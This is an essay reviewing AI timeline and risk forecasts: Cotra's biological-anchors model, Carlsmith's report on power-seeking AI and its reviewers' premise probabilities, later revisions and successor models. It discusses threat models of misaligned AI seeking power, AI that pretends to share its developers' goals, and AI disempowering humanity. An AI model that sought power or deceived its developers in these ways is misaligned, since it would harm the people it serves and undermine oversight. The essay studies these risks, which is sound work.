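The tournament had no question about the training requirement. Kokotajlo considered the requirement the most important input and thought that a comparison without it was only practice for the real question. Changing that input alone gave him his median of about 2030. The researcher agreed that it mattered more, but pointed out that anyone who accepted Cotra's requirement still had to decide between 2050 and 2090.

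### Kidneys and dialysis machines

To get from the brain to an AI system, Cotra had compared natural designs with human ones, such as kidneys with dialysis machines, leaves with solar panels, and the brain's energy efficiency with a computer chip's. *Open Thread 422* reports that she used these comparisons to put AI about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one. In 2026, David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, noticed that most of them have little to do with how good machine learning algorithms were in 2020, and that someone who made them 20 years earlier or later would have reached a very similar figure.

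The year matters because Cotra's model assumes that algorithms keep improving from 2020 onwards. If the requirement halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of about 250 in 20 years, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who used her method in 2000 would therefore have expected AI to almost catch up with the brain by 2020, but Cotra, using it in 2020, put AI 2.5 orders of magnitude behind.

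An error in this gap could have a large effect on the forecast. A model that needs 2.5 orders of magnitude less computation per second also needs less training data, so by Cotra's formula the computation required for training falls by about 4.5 orders of magnitude. In the medium-horizon example, that would bring the date forward from 2045 to about 2034. Nobody has shown that the gap should have been zero, but the comparisons don't establish its size in 2020.

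The comparisons had helped persuade Alexander when he wrote *Biological Anchors*, and he now asked whether everyone had missed the problem. Shah had come close to spotting it a few months earlier, when he suggested checking whether the gap stayed constant over time. But if Schneider-Joseph is right, a constant gap would count against the model, which assumes that AI is catching up.

### What Carlsmith's reviewers thought of his premises

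Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities for his premises, so we can see where they disagreed with him. Columns 1 to 6 of the table correspond to his premises: (1) people can build the AI systems he describes by 2070, (2) they have strong incentives to build them, (3) safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, (4) unsafe ones cause more than $1 trillion of damage, (5) humanity permanently loses power, and (6) this loss is an existential catastrophe.

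| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | More than 77% | AI will come sooner, and people will waste any warnings |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | AI will come sooner, and a major failure would probably be fatal |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | The report should ask how the world could become safe |
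| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | It neglects the balance between safe and unsafe AI, and people giving AI power voluntarily |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | It says too little about timelines and about biases in decisions to use AI |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | People may avoid major failures, and perhaps AI should have power |
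| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None | 2% | AI will come later, and building it may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | Smaller failures will lead people to fix the problem |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% | Varied |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | AI will come later, and people can probably correct it |
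| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | AI will come later, and it may be easy to train it not to seek power |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | 50% | None | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% | It neglects human misuse of AI |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | It needs a better argument that AI will seek power |

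The six figures for Soares are quick guesses from his comments. Carlsmith suspected that the computer scientist had misread the last premise.

Seven of the 12 individual reviewers gave a lower total probability than Carlsmith, and five gave a higher one. Their median of about 3% was fairly close to his 5%, but the highest total was almost four million times the lowest. Estimates for the first premise ranged from 10% to over 99%, and estimates for the third ranged from 0.1% to 90%.

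Some reviewers had reasons for skepticism that a probability doesn't convey. Aschenbrenner described China as a badly misaligned agent that probably seeks power and has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He was worried about China, but his example suggests that a powerful agent with the wrong goals won't necessarily take over. Garfinkel and Thorstad both doubted that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, and Thorstad later developed his doubts in his paper on power-seeking theorems.

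Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about whether a disaster would make people more careful. Soares called COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and said governments still hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although its benefits are doubtful and only a handful of academics defend it. He also thought AI might give no such warning, because it might go quickly from being too weak to cause a trillion dollars of damage to being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly convincing, but answered that the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. He expected bans and international agreements if a rogue AI system killed 50 million people.

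The reviewers discussed timelines less thoroughly. Soares thought that models like Cotra's gave "pretty conservative estimates", partly because he expected human-level intelligence to need less computation than the brain uses. Carlsmith replied that he was mostly relying on other people's work and that debating timelines probably wasn't the best use of their time. That was a reasonable response in a review of a report about danger, and Nanda did ask for more on timelines. But Carlsmith's first premise relied partly on Cotra's forecast, so both sets of reviewers could miss a mistake in her inputs.

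### The superforecasters' review

In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment published 21 superforecasters' reviews of the power-seeking report. The FTX Future Fund had started the project, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. The superforecasters first worked alone and then challenged one another's views on a shared platform. The table gives their medians from the final round in May.

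They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of his argument. Their first three medians multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought people were quite likely to face strong incentives to build AI that is hard to make safe, but very unlikely to lose control of the world as a result. In answer to a separate question, they gave a 6% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if people developed artificial general intelligence by 2070.

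Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters' lower estimates hadn't changed his own much. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, didn't know how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions, and had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also thought their 40% for the last premise was largely a judgment about ethics, where forecasting skill might not help. But he became somewhat more skeptical of his own view, reasoning that lower estimates had to reduce his confidence if higher ones would have raised it.

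### Whether multiplying premises makes the total too low

Soares argued that Carlsmith's method would produce a low number almost regardless of the facts. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they may choose something around 50% for each premise. Six premises at 50% give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy. His example is an article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's ultimately successful campaign for the Republican nomination might fail.

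Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, but people often don't adjust the later probabilities enough. For example, if Trump gets through the first few stages of a campaign, he is probably a better campaigner than expected, so he is also more likely to get through the rest.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. In a careful world, each of six stages towards disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and in a careless world, each has a 90% chance. Any one stage then has a 50% chance, and someone who multiplies six of these gets 1.6%. But once the first stage has happened, the world is probably careless, and the chance of the second is 82%. The correct probability of all six is:

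0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

Soares also showed that the method can be used against Carlsmith's conclusion. Suppose humanity will survive only if three things go right, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then only 22.5%. Soares used these numbers, which weren't his real estimates, to argue that the answer depends heavily on whether you divide the path to disaster or the path to safety into stages.

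Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply very small probabilities. He thought the argument for AI catastrophe had at least three separate parts, namely that people build the systems, that making them safe is hard, and that people fail. He also doubted that all three things in Soares's example would be necessary for survival. If safe AI turned out to be easy to build, for instance, people might manage without much time or skill.

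He agreed that something like general incompetence could make several premises true at once, and said the best solution was to make it a separate premise. He was also considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because in a world where AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, people may be likely to lose control completely.

Lifland made the related objection that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to imagine one AI system, or one group of them, and ask whether it would take over. But humanity is safe only if nobody will release a dangerous system. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing one, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Lifland compared planning for AI to playing a board game, where a good player aims for positions that are likely to win instead of just avoiding immediate losses.

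Carlsmith thought that asking how to reach a good future would bring in too many other subjects, such as human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that the report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody releases such systems. Lifland still used Carlsmith's six premises for his own estimate, and multiplying their probabilities gave him 30%, so the result of this method doesn't have to be low if the probabilities are high.

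The reviews contain some evidence of the bias. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. Soares got 69% from six stages and 77% from three. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while the median of their overall estimates was 1%. In all three cases the estimate with more stages was lower, as Soares predicted, but the gaps could have other causes. He thought some catastrophes fell outside the premises, and multiplying a group's medians doesn't generally give the median of its members' totals.

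### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy also invited criticism from anyone through its 2023 essay contest on AI timelines and risk, the AI Worldviews Contest. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and these winners:

| Prize | Winner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect advanced AI within 30 years |
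| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun efforts to keep it safe |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | What comparable cases suggest about the chance of an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitation probably poses no existential risk |
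| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk |

Schukraft didn't say that any of these essays had changed the foundation's views. He wrote that the judges didn't endorse every argument, that they sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected, and that other judges could reasonably have chosen different winners. Bates's subject was close to Hobbhahn's complaint about Cotra's fixed inputs, but none of the six essays focused mainly on how fast algorithms were improving.

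The foundation gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The tournament's superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI far below Carlsmith's 5% for existential catastrophe. Yet Hadshar reports that both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 to spend on existential risks. Open Philanthropy could have accepted the superforecasters' lower numbers and still had a reason to fund AI safety.

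### How independent the reviewers were

We can't tell how many of the reviewers had financial ties to Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith says that the foundation solicited the 12 individual reviews, but not whether it paid for them, and he doesn't list the named reviewers' employers. Some reviewers had clear connections to the foundation or to Carlsmith. Roodman had written a report for the foundation. Soares works at MIRI, which the foundation had funded, and he and his colleagues had criticized a draft of Carlsmith's report before Soares wrote his review. Garfinkel had discussed the argument with Carlsmith. Open Philanthropy also funded the superforecasters' reviews of the report.

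The tournament was more independent when it took place, because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it. In December 2022, two months after it ended, the foundation recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years to the tournament's organizers. The researcher who compared the tournament's forecasts with Cotra's inputs had begun working with the organizers that November.

These connections evidently didn't produce agreement. Soares, whose organization had taken the foundation's money, put the risk at more than 15 times Carlsmith's estimate, while Thorstad, reviewing at the foundation's invitation, dismissed it almost entirely. The reviewers' expertise may have mattered more than their connections. One reader of the published reviews was surprised to find no mainstream machine learning researchers among the reviewers. Philosophers and forecasters can test whether an argument is coherent, but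 people who train large models are more likely to notice that algorithms are improving faster than a forecast assumes.

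## How corrections reached the people who relied on the reports

In 2022, about a year after releasing his report, Carlsmith raised his headline estimate of the risk. Cotra revised her headline forecast that year too, almost two years after releasing her report, and now expected transformative AI sooner. Both revisions came before ChatGPT's release. People who followed Carlsmith's and Cotra's reasoning were likely to hear about the changes, but someone who had copied a figure once had no particular reason to check it again.

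### Carlsmith's one-sentence revision

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a sentence to the abstract of his preprint saying that his estimate had gone up since April 2021 and was now above 10%. The abstract still gives the original estimate of about 5% just before this, so anyone who reads the whole abstract sees both numbers.

In that sentence, he didn't explain the change or give new probabilities for his six premises, and the original ones still multiply to 5.1%. A reader who wants to use the premises with the new total has to guess which of them he raised. Doubling either the third or the fifth would give about 10%. Raising the third, from 40% to 80%, would mean he now thought it much more likely that safe systems are hard to build, while raising the fifth would mean he had lost confidence in people's ability to contain a disaster.

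### Cotra's new dates

Cotra explained herself at much greater length. On 2 August 2022, she published a new set of personal forecasts and compared them with her views from 2020:

| Probability of transformative AI | Reached by, in 2020 | Reached by, in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra's probability for 2036, the year in Karnofsky's original question, rose from 15% to 35%, which roughly triples the odds. She expected her numbers to keep changing. When readers pointed out that she had put 10% before 2026 but only another 5% between 2026 and 2030, she was tempted to move the 10% to 2027 or 2028.

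Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model could be transformative. She had previously imagined that such a model would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought a model that could automate most of the work of developing AI would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made progress ten times as fast would need only one.

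This also shortened the horizon she thought training would need. She had expected long horizons mainly because a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently. A model that writes AI code might not have to, since it can learn from the enormous amount of existing code. She therefore gave significant weight to a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. Her short-horizon anchor had averaged about 32 seconds, so this model would need about a thirtieth of the computation.

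Some of her other reasons were simpler. In 2020, a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. Correcting this brings the date forward by about two and a half years at the growth rates in the earlier medium-horizon example. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, and AI had done better on some tests than forecasters had predicted. Davidson's research persuaded her that rising investment and partly automated research would speed up progress.

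One change instead moved the forecast later. DeepMind had found, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should train a model of a given size on more data than they had been using. Cotra's method starts from a model the size of a brain, so more data meant more computation and a later date. A reader objected that it was odd for a way of training good models with less computation to make AI seem further off.

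When Cotra moved her date from 2050 to 2040, she did not list a new measurement of algorithmic progress among her reasons. Someone who adopted the better date could therefore still be using the growth rate that caused most of the original error.

Cotra attributed most of the revision to thinking and conversation rather than to events. The people she thanked included Shulman, Christiano, Davidson and Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had argued under her original post that her training requirements were too high. The criticism that reached her came largely from people she already talked to.

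A commenter on Alexander's 2026 retrospective found it suspicious that Cotra and Carlsmith had both shifted their views in the same direction as the people around them, though he noted that they did so before ChatGPT. Cotra had worried about something similar, because for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have said they were too short. She also saw a pressure against making a large revision, which would make her earlier judgment look worse.

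### What the revision changed at the foundation

Cotra's update is some of the most direct evidence on whether her dates affected Open Philanthropy's spending. She wrote that an earlier date should in theory lead the foundation to give more money to AI risk relative to other areas, such as biological risks, but that in practice it made no difference. Even on her old dates, the foundation wanted to spend more on AI risk but lacked the staff time to find and evaluate grants.

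She expected the main effect to be that she would sound more forceful and "less sheepish" about urgency when she tried to recruit people to work on AI safety or policy. She had already steered her own career in a direction that looked as good or better if AI came sooner.

This fits Shah's view that the 30-year median had little effect on technical grants. Cotra's estimate rose from 15% to 35%, further above Karnofsky's 10% threshold for 2036. A drop to 5% would have been a much better test of whether the foundation's priorities depended on her forecast.

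Beckstead's prize came closer to such a test. He announced it on 23 September 2022, seven weeks after Cotra's update, and gave a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043. A straight line between Cotra's new figures for 2040 and 2050 gives about 53% by 2043, above his upper threshold of 45%. Their milestones differ somewhat, but if he had adopted Cotra's revised dates, he would have crossed that threshold before anyone entered the contest.

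### Where the old numbers remain

News of Cotra's revision spread quickly among people who followed the subject. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, posted a link on the effective altruism movement's forum within an hour. The title gave the new date without its probability distribution, as had happened with the old date. Later that day, a commenter asked him to add the word "median" or the 15% chance by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040.

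A person who finds the original announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, may not notice that Cotra revised her view in 2022. In the summer of 2026, its text still had no notice of the revision. The update appears below the text in a list of well over a hundred pages that link there, under a title that doesn't include the new date. Cotra had not given a median in the announcement, so there was no number to correct, but readers who go on to the report have no warning that she changed her mind.

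The documents differ in how much they tell their readers:

| Document | Old figure | Information about the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's preprint | 5% | New figure in the same paragraph |
| Cotra's 2020 announcement | None in the post itself | A link among many others |
| 80,000 Hours' current profile | 5% | New figure cited as well |
| Yudkowsky's post of December 2025 | 5% and 30 years | None |
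| Alexander's 2026 retrospective | The 2050s | States that Cotra moved to 2040 in 2022 |

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky quoted Carlsmith's 5% estimate more than three and a half years after Carlsmith had increased it. Yudkowsky was asking about the foundation's beliefs before ChatGPT, and he dated Cotra's 30-year median to 2020. But Carlsmith and Cotra had both revised their estimates before ChatGPT, so those revisions belong in an account of that period. Another participant pointed out that Cotra had shortened her timelines considerably after two years, and asked whether an organization that corrects itself that fast can be hopelessly broken. Yudkowsky could answer that he was asking who controlled the money, and Cotra herself says her revision did not redirect it.

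Many of the documents that cited the reports needed no correction. Hilton's 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours used Carlsmith's definition of the danger but a different probability, so Carlsmith's new overall estimate didn't make it wrong. 80,000 Hours can also reach people who never reread old pages, because it has published an episode about changes in forecasts in each of the last two years, most recently *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

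### Crox's rerun of the takeoff model

In February 2025, John Crox, an outsider, reran Davidson's model with measured growth rates that Epoch AI had collected for spending, hardware and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it had grown by a factor of about 10.7.

Cotra's forecasts came close on spending and the price of computation, but left out the length of training runs, which was also growing. The largest error was in algorithms, whose efficiency had grown about threefold each year instead of the 1.3 times she had assumed. Astral Codex Ten traces this error to her reliance on a study of image classifiers. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on the task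 in that study, while much more room remained at the frontier. Even if Cotra had used the study's 16-month halving time unadjusted, she would have assumed growth of only about 1.7 times a year.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, and many of the plausible requirements are around twelve orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the time needed is:

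12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Starting from 2020, the first rate gives 2042 and the second gives 2032, a decade earlier. Neither Cotra nor Davidson could have spotted the difference between the two rates from a year or two of data.

The calculation leaves out the limit on spending. Crox estimated that companies' spending was growing about 2.5 times a year, and that they could not keep this up much beyond 2030, when the leading companies would each have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. If spending stopped growing in 2030 and everything else continued, effective compute would grow about 4.3 times a year, and the twelve orders of magnitude would take about 13 years instead of 12. If spending had stopped growing in 2026, the same increase would take about 15 years.

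The slower rate is also uncertain. Crox himself put the original model's growth at about 2.5 times a year and the measured growth at about 12 times. The crossing takes 30 years at the first rate and 11 at the second, so the correction looks even larger.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 once it has Epoch's numbers. Crox had in fact made two changes, and the growth rates account for only part of the move:

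| Version of the model | Year of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's best guess | 2040 |
| With measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| With a lower training requirement | 2032 |
| With both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox's figure of 2030 is an average of three scenarios, which run from 2026 to 2035. He called his second change the more debatable one. He guessed that late-2024 AI systems could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated how much effective compute had gone into training them. Davidson had put six orders of magnitude between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Crox measured forward from the 2024 systems and arrived at a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP for full automation, about 5,000 times lower than Davidson's.

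That requirement no longer depends on brains, genomes or evolution. The agreement between Crox's date and the forecasts of 2026 therefore supports the idea of effective compute more than the biological anchors. With Davidson's original requirement, which he based on Cotra's, the corrected model still gives a date several years after 2030. The 2.5% is a guess. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and found it hard to connect the number to evidence.

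A correction from someone other than the original author depends heavily on a widely read person passing it on. Crox's correction attracted much less attention than the reports it corrected. One reader was "genuinely puzzled" that so careful an update had received a tenth as many votes as a recent fictional scenario about a two-year takeoff. Another, who follows the subject, had never seen it until Lifland sent it to him. Alexander, who had explained the original model to his readers in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, told them about the rerun in February 2026, a year after Crox published it.

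### Whether Open Philanthropy held back the takeoff report

Davidson released his report on 23 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. Its median date for full automation was ten years earlier than Cotra's original date. In the December 2025 discussion, Shah imagined "a sufficiently cynical observer" saying that Open Philanthropy had been unwilling to publish a report about early dates and rapid takeoff until ChatGPT made such views respectable.

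Shah didn't believe this. He argued that a large, dysfunctional organization could not have reacted within eight weeks. Its leaders would have had to notice that people no longer made faces at early dates, change their strategy and tell the staff. Someone would then have had to remember the suppressed report, polish it and get it past the people who handled communications.

The engineer who dated Davidson's spreadsheet model to December 2021 added that an essentially final report was ready well before ChatGPT came out. This rules out Davidson having built his model to suit the mood after ChatGPT. It also slightly weakens Shah's argument, because a finished report needs no polishing and an organization can quickly decide to release it. The engineer didn't explain why the report wasn't released sooner.

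Cotra's update is better evidence against the cynical account. *Ajeya Cotra*, a wiki page that collects passages about her, quotes an explanation that she moved her date to 2040 partly because she found Davidson's work convincing. She published that date in August 2022 and thanked Davidson for his research. If the foundation had wanted to hide the implications of his model, it would probably not have let a senior analyst announce them almost four months before ChatGPT. A shorter delay for ordinary reasons, such as the holidays or a last round of comments, is still possible.

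### Successors to the models

Since 2025, forecasters have mostly corrected the biological anchors report by replacing it. The best-known replacements come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* and whose forecasters include Kokotajlo and Lifland. Its members expect to be wrong and publish an update about every three months.

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the Automated Coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three months after the group released its model, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In its next update, the group shortened its timelines slightly again and said it was somewhat more confident in them.

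The revisions have gone in both directions. One of the group's forecasters moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2032 to 2031 in April 2025, and then to 2033 in July after people found mistakes in the group's earlier timelines model. A reader who had last checked in April would have been relying on a median two years earlier than the July one, but could have found the correction and the reason for it.

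Like Cotra's model, the project's model estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires and when developers will have that much. But it bases the requirement on METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR calls this length the time horizon. It is different from Cotra's horizon length, which was the amount of experience in one piece of training data. A model could learn from one-second examples and still complete tasks that take a person a day.

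People disagree about whether this means the new models build on hers. In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that everyone should derive their timelines from a version of Cotra's model, and not average its date with one from a separate method such as extrapolating economic growth. In the 2025 discussion, he confirmed that he sees his work as building on hers. Another participant thought his models were "obviously not building on Cotra's thing" and found it strange that he credited her. Yudkowsky could not imagine how anyone would build something sound on her model. He said he would probably not have objected to her report if Open Philanthropy had labeled it as obviously wrong but possibly useful to somebody later.

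Kokotajlo got his median of about 2030 by putting his own inputs into Cotra's spreadsheet. The current model no longer needs her biological anchors, so a mistake about the brain does not carry over into it, but a mistake in the idea of effective compute would. For example, if better algorithms and more chips are not interchangeable, then Cotra, Davidson, Crox and the AI Futures Project all have the same problem, and their agreement about dates is weaker evidence than it seems.

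*AI 2027*, a successor to the reports, also has a year in its title that can't be revised as its authors' views change. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder is now 2028. Lifland thought the scenario described a plausible and perhaps the single most likely year, and he pointed out that the website had explained this clearly. Yudkowsky thought the title would damage the group's credibility when 2027 came. Kokotajlo replied that he would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained in time, and that in hindsight *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better. After several newspapers had covered the group's later forecasts, the group changed its website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default instead of Lifland's, to reduce confusion about whose forecast visitors were seeing.

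### The corrected forecasts in 2026

Cotra has kept revising her forecasts. In a later exchange with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she gave a 25% chance of a somewhat less demanding milestone by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model gave transformative AI about a 5% chance by 2028 and about 10% by 2031 or 2032. A reader who compared the two forecasts concluded that she had raised her probabilities about fivefold, although part of the difference comes from the easier milestone. Her model also estimated when training the system would become affordable, which comes before someone builds it.

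Now at METR, she publishes forecasts that people can check within months. In January 2026, she predicted how much AI would improve during the year. By early March, she found her forecast for software tasks much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, and in the summer she decided that this prediction had failed. When she scored it properly for *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the result was more ambiguous than she had assumed. These errors suggest that she still tends to underestimate near-term progress, but they don't directly show when AI will transform the economy.

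Karnofsky now expects transformative AI much sooner than he did in 2021, but in the 2025 discussion he lowered the upper end of his range for the probability of an AI takeover from 90% to around 50%.

Not everyone has accepted the earlier dates. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, experts gave a median year of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100, and a median probability of 80% that it does. Simply multiplying gives about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, slightly lower than the 47% for transformative AI in Cotra's original model. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so someone could expect enormous changes in the 2030s and still give a late date. But late dates from expert panels are not a safe default either, because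 participants in the institute's 2022 tournament badly underestimated how fast spending on AI would grow.

Even the corrected growth rate may need correcting. Ho and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that the pace of algorithmic progress was still very uncertain. If we assume that computation has grown 3.6 times a year since 2020, which is Epoch's figure, and repeat the simplified calculation with different rates for algorithms, the date moves by ten years:

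| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, as Cotra and Davidson assumed | 18 years | 2038 |
| 3 times, as Crox used | 12 years | 2032 |
| 10 times, a 2026 estimate | 8 years | 2028 |

People may therefore have replaced a date that was too late with one that is too early. One participant in the 2025 discussion gave a 55% chance that by 2037 AI would be able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself. He thought that if this took longer, Cotra would deserve some credit for resisting the much earlier dates of other prominent forecasters. He thought her 2020 forecast was still holding up about as well as the dates Yudkowsky had hinted at.
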